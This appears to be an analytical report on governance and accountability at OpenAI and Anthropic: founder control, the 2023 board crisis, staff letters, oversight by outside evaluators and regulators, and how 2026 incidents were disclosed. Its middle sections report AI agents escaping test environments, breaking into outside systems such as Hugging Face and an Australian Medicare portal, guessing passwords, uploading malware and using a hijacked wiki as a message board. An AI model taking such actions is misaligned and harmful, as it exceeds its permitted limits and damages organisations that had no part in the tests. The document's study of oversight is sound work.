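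Anthropic's approach to founder control also has the advantage of timing. Anthropic created the Class F share before the public could buy stock and described it on the cover of its filing. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare tried to add such control seven years after its listing, and Legal 500 reports that they now face a lawsuit in Delaware. Investors who accept Anthropic's terms can hardly complain that they were not warned, but people who never bought shares have not accepted those terms.

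### The critics' replies

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Directors can easily measure lost revenue but have no agreed way to measure whether a decision benefits humanity. A board may justify releasing a model by saying that it will help to cure disease, or withholding it by saying that this prevents disaster, and outsiders have no common standard for judging both decisions.

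Thezvi questions whether the Trust is suited to judging technical danger, and describes it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic intends the trustees to have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. When Anthropic filed in October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan, a drug company's chief executive, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may be good at questioning managers, and Narasimhan has dealt with strict safety rules, but they would probably still depend on Anthropic's researchers to estimate what a new model could do.

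Directors' financial interests are another concern. The trustees are "financially disinterested", but the directors they elect, who vote on releases, are not necessarily so. Financial Express reports that Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, held 9,410 shares, which would be worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300m of Anthropic stock. Neither fact proves that he would put profit ahead of safety, and he is already very wealthy.

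Founder control raises a different problem, because a founder may care about the mission more than any investor does and still be wrong about a particular risk. Four founders who agree can decide most shareholder votes, and according to thezvi, their partners in overruling the Trust would be employees who chose to work for them. Schneider's theory predicts that such a group will include few people who strongly disagree. Employees who have pledged stock to charity may be less interested in profit, but the pledge does not make them better at noticing a danger that everyone around them has missed.

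### Proposals for redesign

The simplest proposal is disclosure, which would change nobody's powers. Before the listing, loops urged Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and the voting agreement, because the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable AI. Publication would let outsiders check whether the trustees had promised to choose particular kinds of directors, but it would not give them a way to object.

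OpenAI could reduce the overlap between its boards much further than the attorneys general require, while keeping one or two shared directors so that the Foundation stays informed. The separate directors would also need their own staff and advisers, or they would still rely on the company's account.

Anthropic's trustees could be given the power to delay a release for a fixed period, such as 30 days. This would give them time to replace directors or commission an independent test. Companies would object that a rival could release a similar model during the delay, and trustees might use the power too often. A yearly limit on its use would reduce that risk.

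Fried and Reiter's preferred remedy is to let a large majority of investors remove guardians. Anthropic would now have to exclude the founders' share from that vote. The remedy would still do little about guardians who allowed a dangerous but profitable product.

People who bear the risks would gain influence only if outsiders could choose some of the people who oversee the company. A rule like Nav Canada's, which reserves board seats for outside groups, could let public bodies or scientific academies nominate a minority of Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors. Governments might then use their nominees to press for military access or political favours. Giving several unrelated bodies one nomination each would make that harder.

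## How staff at AI developers have used their power

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have little formal power. The main exception is Anthropic's Class E shares, which carry voting rights only on limited matters. But employees can leave, and a company that cannot easily replace them has to take that threat seriously. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Since then, staff at several AI developers have also taken their concerns to journalists, regulators and governments.

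### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On 16 November, Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

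The board announced the decision on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no examples. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day. Three senior researchers also left, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that one of them led a team that evaluated risks from AI.

Few outsiders had any warning. Toner later testified that the directors had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers, and had not let Altman or Brockman give their side (Lopatto, 2026). Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors discussed merging with Anthropic and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI.

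Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also offered to hire every OpenAI employee, and the company later promised to match their pay. These offers meant that OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together without risking unemployment.

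In a letter on Monday, employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they might join Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that 747 of the 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. Murati was the first signatory. Sutskever also signed, three days after he and the other directors announced Altman's dismissal.

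According to the letter, the directors had said that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something to that effect at a meeting with executives. A nonprofit director can defend this position, because her duty is to the organisation's purpose rather than to its survival. But the statement was likely to alarm people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

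On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Employees had suggested Taylor as a director in their letter, so they had helped choose the person who would oversee their chief executive.

### What the former directors said under oath

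In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary the following March, but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

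The new directors owed their seats to the agreement that restored Altman, and they chose WilmerHale to review his dismissal. The polluting plants in Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest when they chose their own auditors. There is no evidence that WilmerHale softened its findings, but outsiders cannot check the summary against the full report.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024. The trial in spring 2026 made public much more of the former directors' account. Toner testified that she had learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the entire board had been extremely concerned about not hearing of the release in advance. Zilis has four children with Musk, but her evidence on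 this point matches Toner's.

McCauley told the court that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This helps reconcile the directors' testimony with WilmerHale's finding about safety. The directors may not have dismissed Altman over a particular dangerous product, but they could not supervise safety if they did not trust his reports about it.

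OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman as chief executive but no independent way to investigate him, and their case against him also depended heavily on insiders. Sutskever's memo alleged that Altman had misrepresented a lawyer's view on whether a model needed an internal safety review. Sutskever testified that he had taken this from Murati and had not checked it with the lawyer. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

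At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, expert witnesses disagreed about whether the company's deals had treated its nonprofit fairly. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. The jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to OpenAI's original mission, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains. Musk said he would appeal. The court made insiders answer questions under oath, which met part of Bovens's test of accountability, but it did not judge their conduct or impose consequences.

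### Why the staff supported Altman

Money is one possible explanation. Before the crisis, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86bn. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if the company collapsed. Microsoft's promise to match employees' pay reduced what they could lose, but it was unclear whether the promise covered the value of shares they already held.

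Only 23 people did not sign the letter, so comparing staff with large and small shareholdings cannot settle the question. Even if none of the 23 owned shares, most employees with small shareholdings could still have signed.

Loyalty probably mattered to some of the staff. Brockman and the three researchers resigned before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so they were not simply following a better offer. But loyalty does not explain Murati's conduct very well. She had complained to Altman in 2022 about his management and supplied much of the evidence against him. She testified in 2026 that he had sometimes been deceptive.

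Most of the staff also knew nothing of the board's reasons beyond the phrase about candour. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Toner said Murati showed no interest in telling her team that her own concerns had influenced the decision. More information might have persuaded some employees to wait, although Murati knew more than almost anyone and was the first to sign.

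Fear that OpenAI would collapse fits her behaviour better. She testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Sutskever, who still thought badly of Altman's management, said publicly that he wanted to reunite the company.

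The fear of being left behind can spread quickly. Suppose 250 OpenAI employees want Altman back regardless of what their colleagues do, and another 500 mainly want to avoid staying at a company that everyone else has quit. Once the first 250 threaten to leave, the other 500 have a reason to sign too. The letter then has 750 signatures, although only a third of the signatories have strong views about Altman. Near-unanimity is therefore weak evidence of how many employees thought the board was wrong about him.

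The best-supported of these explanations is fear that the company would collapse, which the board's silence made worse. That fear is hard to separate from financial self-interest, because anyone who expected the company to fail would also expect their shares to lose their value. The employees held the directors to account for a hasty and badly explained decision. But they also protected the chief executive from the board that was supposed to supervise him, before they knew most of the evidence against him.

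### Departure agreements and the right to warn

Employees who disagree with a company can leave and tell outsiders what they know, unless an agreement prevents them. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. The agreements also barred them from mentioning the restriction. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

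Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He expected to lose vested equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known its exit agreements allowed this, and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Vox then published company documents with similar terms that Altman had signed. OpenAI dropped the policy and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise the company.

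Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements too, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had stopped using them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

These agreements could have distorted what outsiders heard even if OpenAI never enforced them. Suppose ten researchers leave, five worried about safety and five satisfied. If the worried five stay silent to protect their equity and the others speak freely, journalists will hear only praise, and the company will appear safer than if nobody had spoken.

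In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies for four commitments:

- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
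- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed

The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, whereas many AI risks involve none. The Boeing inquiry had found a similar gap, since employees had no legal duty to share some of the information they withheld from the regulator.

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors in March 2024, but a report to such a hotline does not have to reach anyone outside the company. That July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to federal officials.

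Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. The protection applies even if the danger doesn't involve a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports.

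The protection against retaliation covers staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These people are the most likely to notice a danger, but a software engineer who comes across one by chance may not qualify. The act also gives staff no general right to take their concerns to a newspaper, which the 2024 signatories wanted as a last resort.

### Pacing the Frontier

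On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into outside companies.

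The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). These tools would give governments and companies the option of slowing down later. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and their statement did not commit anyone to using the tools.

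The companies largely agreed with their staff. Amodei signed the statement himself. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which quotes the company. This support made the request harder to dismiss as the view of a few discontented employees. It also makes the statement weak evidence that staff act as a check on their leaders, since an employee risks little by signing something her chief executive has also signed.

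Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to resist the kind of pressure the Pentagon had put on Anthropic (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk.

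The four letters would have given power to different people:

| Staff letter | Who received the request | What staff wanted | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI's board | The board's resignation and Altman's return | Altman and new directors |
| Right to warn, June 2024 | AI companies | Freedom to report risks | Staff, and the outsiders who receive their reports |
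| Military use, 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Limits on how the military uses AI | Company leaders who resist the government |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government | Tools for slowing AI development | Governments, if they build the tools and use them |

A demand for power inside a company can succeed within days, as the 2023 letter did, but it leaves the decision with insiders. An appeal to a government is slower, and the government may ignore it or use its new powers badly, but it can create a check that remains after the signatories have left or changed their minds. Staff who support a government's power to slow AI development can still reasonably want their employer to resist that government's use of AI for surveillance.

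### Are scarce staff a useful check?

Brookings' *Researchers United*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers are an important check on AI companies. It says that very few people can extend what the best models do and that training more researchers takes years, so a company might not survive losing them. They also understand the technology and can act faster than legislators. The essay suggests that they often hear more criticism than executives, have less pride at stake in changing their minds, and have less reason to maximise the share price.

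Researchers who are hard to replace have influence only if enough of them object at once. Suppose a company needs at least 80 of its 100 key researchers to finish a model. If 30 object and leave, the company cannot finish it. If only ten leave, the work continues, and the company has ten fewer critics on its staff. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's readiness for highly advanced AI, testified that she left after learning in late 2024 that the company would dissolve her team. She believed OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without that kind of work.

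The essay acknowledges that no single employee may be able to stop a release, and that executives control the enormous budgets needed to train models. It therefore encourages staff to organise, and suggests they could elect a representative to the board or form a council that advises executives. It also encourages them to resist hiring only "true believers". Such resistance would slow the loss of disagreement that Schneider predicted.

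The events of November 2023 show that staff can have this power, but not that they will use it for safety. An elected staff director might have improved the outcome by telling employees more about the board's reasons and warning the board how staff would react. But if 97% of employees supported Altman, they might have elected someone who would never vote to dismiss him.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes wider changes. One of its models is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees shares with ten times the usual votes. It also suggests worker committees that include support staff as well as elite engineers. But it warns that employees may lack information and cannot be relied on to serve the public when a few of them stand to make a lot of money.

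Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires". Some were looking for ways to give money away, so wealth does not make them indifferent to other people. But a larger shareholding can raise an employee's possible gain as much as her possible loss, so it does not necessarily make her more cautious.

Suppose a release would raise the share price by 2%, but could also cause a disaster that made the shares worthless. An employee with $10m of shares would gain $200,000 or lose $10m, so on average she profits from the release if the chance of disaster is below about 2%. The threshold is the same for an employee with $100,000 of shares, who would gain $2,000 or lose $100,000. The people the disaster would harm might find even a 0.1% chance unacceptable, but neither calculation includes their losses.

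Replacing shares with cash would reduce this conflict, but it would not make employees representative of the public, because they chose to build AI and their employers selected them for it. *Shared Code* therefore also proposes a rotating stakeholder council of experts and members of the public. The council could hold a seat on the company's board or work under a separate agreement with the company, like the oversight board that reviews content decisions at Meta. Juries of experts could judge whether safety test results had crossed an acceptable limit.

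A council would bring in people who own no shares and did not choose to work on AI. Its members would probably know less about the technology than the directors who struggled to supervise Altman, and would still have to learn about it from someone. Employees could help by giving evidence without their managers present. They could do this without representing the public, but they would need protection from retaliation, and the council would need the power to act on their evidence.

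## How AI developers answered to outsiders in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI agents run by several developers broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in building or testing the agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task on its own, for example by running programs and visiting websites. Most of the break-ins happened while developers were training or testing their models, and there were no reported injuries. The incidents tested the developers' accountability to outsiders, because the developers had to decide whom to tell, how soon and how much.

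### Who told whom about the break-ins

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the main dates from a talk OpenAI gave in August. Another OpenAI agent had already entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates for that case come from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) explain the other incidents, which happened during security tests.

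| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected learned | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Weekend of 11 July | 20 July, after earlier warning signs | Hugging Face detected it, and learned on 20 July who was responsible | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | The Australian government |
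| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google, three companies | May | End of July | Google says it notified authorities | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

Anthropic was the only one of the three developers to make its incidents public before anyone else did. It started telling the affected organisations three days after it found the first three incidents, and told the public six days after finding them. But the earliest of those three had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the fourth incident for about seven months.

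Most of the victims would probably not have found out on their own. The first two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Hugging Face was the exception, because it detected and stopped an attack on its systems, then reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

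#### The delay over Medicare

OpenAI took at most 54 days to discover and record the Medicare breach, then another 29 days to report it. It emailed its report at 2.42am to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, used for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email the next afternoon and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

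The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). His own government was responsible for the last two weeks of delay before the public learned of the breach. The emails show that officials worried OpenAI would announce it first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to make it public without mutual agreement. Telling an affected organisation is therefore no substitute for telling the public, because the organisation can have its own reasons for silence.

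Kwon told the Australian parliament that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had learned that it was better to share partial information early. OpenAI had published a reporting framework on 16 September, under which it would disclose some incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. If the longer limit had applied from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI contacted Services Australia.

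#### Deciding that nobody needs to know

Google gave a different reason for not disclosing its incidents publicly, saying that they had caused no harm and that its model had stopped each time it identified a system as real. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google did notify authorities. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, thought the lack of damage was beside the point because models were carrying out real attacks outside their permitted limits.

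Google's model had guessed a password to enter another company's service, and Google was judging its own conduct in deciding whether to publish this. If the decision had been left to Google alone, outsiders could not have considered whether it was right. A strict rule that developers must publish even trivial events could, however, make the important ones harder to find.

OpenAI also kept quiet about agents that took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Researchers calling themselves the Nightingale Collective had found about 18,000 posts by the agents. OpenAI replied that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity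 Incident*. That was a fair description of the problem, but OpenAI could have disclosed the incident without a standard.

One disclosure often led to another. OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular, the security firm that had built its tests. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular informed all the affected developers in late July. Google therefore learned about its incidents from a contractor, after OpenAI had gone public and when Anthropic had done so or was about to.

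The number of incidents each company has found is a poor guide to how safe it is, because a company that doesn't search will have none to report. Anthropic first checked 141,006 test runs and later widened its search to about 481 million records. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, and it has notified more than 100 organisations. OpenAI's longer list could mean that its agents behaved worse, that more of them had internet access or that it searched harder.

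### How far the explanations went

OpenAI (2026) announced that its own safety and security committee would oversee the review of the Hugging Face attack. In its technical report, the company was candid about some failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Staff saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

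OpenAI also brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis, but it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That scope included the agents' behaviour during the attack but did not cover the warnings in May and June. Investigators of the Columbia and 737 MAX accidents learned most from how managers had responded to earlier warnings. The public has only OpenAI's own account of how its managers responded to theirs.

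Anthropic agreed to broader terms when it commissioned METR to investigate its four incidents. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides can extend it. Anthropic found the January incident while collecting records to send to METR for this review.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access and they had believed the real systems were simulated. It contrasted its case favourably with OpenAI's. In September, after more analysis, Anthropic said the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been willing to act recklessly. It was most concerned about its Mythos 5 model, which had uploaded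 malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

The July explanation was more flattering to the company, since a misconfigured test is easier to fix than a reckless model. Anthropic acknowledged relying too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It had published quickly and then corrected itself within six weeks, which served outsiders better than waiting for a complete account would have. A developer's first explanation is therefore best treated as provisional.

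The Australian parliamentary inquiry came closest to accountability in Bovens's sense. Kwon travelled from the United States to answer questions on 6 October and accepted that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". The chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting compulsory. By late November, when it released the emails at a senator's request, it was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. The inquiry provided a forum, questions and a judgement, but any serious consequence for OpenAI was still some way off.

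### Promises that a company can rewrite

Developers also answer to outsiders by publishing rules for their own conduct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, describes the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable. It originally included a pledge to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer committed to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

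Under the policy's earlier rules, the chief executive and a senior safety official proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors chosen by the Trust did not become a majority of the board until April. Time magazine reported that Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had read an early draft. Painter, an outsider, could comment on the change but could not block it, so his review was consultation rather than accountability.

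Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time that it made little sense to keep a unilateral commitment while competitors raced ahead. The argument has some force, because a careful company's pause may leave the public no safer if a careless company overtakes it. But if every developer promises to stop only when it is ahead, a company in a close race can always say that it isn't ahead. Such a promise is more useful if an outsider can verify who is ahead and tell all the companies to stop together.

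OpenAI had made a similar change to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The company wrote that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Both policies let a competitor's conduct lower a company's obligations, but OpenAI's clause concerned the safeguards around a dangerous model, while Anthropic's concerned whether to keep developing one.

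OpenAI now has less freedom than Anthropic in one respect. The attorneys general's terms let OpenAI's safety committee halt a release that the Preparedness Framework would allow. OpenAI can rewrite the framework on its own, but it needs the attorneys general's agreement to change the terms.

When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Amodei made a new promise that the company would pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times). The listing documents are worded more cautiously. Thezvi concludes from them that Anthropic will not slow down alone and thinks pacing is worthwhile only if the whole industry takes part.

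Those positions are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay any system it believed was unsafe, while an industry-wide slowdown would also cover systems each company considered safe. But the February policy allows development to continue in some cases where safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic would decide which commitment to follow, and outsiders cannot tell which it would choose.

Anthropic would also decide whether it had crossed its own warning thresholds. In November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said it looked as though the company had already passed its policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against the policy. Well-informed outsiders could therefore challenge Anthropic's assessment but could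 not make a binding ruling on it.

### Who checks the developers

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and tests advanced models before and after release. The European Commission has had powers to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. These three checks differ in almost every part of the accountability relationship:

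| | METR | UK AI Security Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | The developer invites METR | The British government | EU law |
| Who pays | Donors, while developers provide access and free use of their models | British taxpayers | The EU budget, partly |
| What the reviewer can see | What the developer agrees to share | Models that developers agree to share | Documents and models that it has legal power to demand |
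| Who publishes | METR, sometimes after the developer's redactions | The institute | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| Who can punish | Nobody directly | Nobody directly | The Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

#### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. That removes one of the conflicts of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, but the developer still chooses whether to invite the reviewer. A reviewer that depends on access could soften its criticism to avoid being shut out, and a company that expects a bad review can refuse one.

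METR does not seem to have softened its criticism of Anthropic. In February Anthropic published a risk report with a section on AI that automates research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR had seen an internal review of the report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

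Anthropic then gave METR more access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training and unreleased models and interviewed staff. It published its findings on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but this estimate is very uncertain.

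METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is the clearest case of an outside reviewer using privileged access to tell the public that a developer's account was misleading.

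Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning, however. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

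That is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide which ones. An independent official could read the full evidence in confidence and check whether each redaction was necessary. Airlines and nuclear plants already give their regulators information that competitors never see.

#### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. McCandlish says this is separate from METR's November report. Permanent evaluators might notice a warning in May that a team invited in August would learn about too late. They could also come to share the staff's assumptions, as Boeing's representatives did when they worked for the FAA inside Boeing.

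The conditions of an evaluator's appointment will matter more than where the evaluator works. An evaluator whom Anthropic can dismiss, and who needs its permission to publish, would differ little from an internal safety team. A fixed term and a right to report serious dangers to a government would make the position harder to weaken, especially if someone other than Anthropic paid the salary.

#### The British institute

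The UK AI Security Institute has public funding and chooses its own staff, so it is more independent of developers than an invited contractor. But like a contractor, it depends on their cooperation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Financial Times revealed in September that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but outside inspection would be very weak if developers could refuse it whenever they launched a new model.

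Testing can also endanger outsiders. On 4 August the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Although it disclosed the incident itself, evaluators also need rules for reporting their mistakes, particularly when one firm tests models for several developers. The incidents at Irregular, for example, affected four companies.

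#### Agreements and laws

The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so companies can withdraw from the audits. If the companies also choose and pay their auditors, the accord will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

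The EU's powers are the strongest of these checks because the Commission can demand information and impose fines. But the law mainly applies to models that companies put on the EU market, and the Next Web notes that the law's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said it never intended to release that model. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, so the rules might cover part of the incident.

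This gap matters because the incidents happened before release or inside the company. A law that applies only once a product is on sale works for products like toasters, which cannot harm outsiders during development, but an AI agent in training can attack another company over the internet.

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Their value will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether the state acts on the findings. The two-year wait is also long for this industry. METR estimates that Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would previously have made in two years.

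### The Pentagon's demand

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department, also an outside stakeholder, asked Anthropic to loosen a safety commitment so that it could use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

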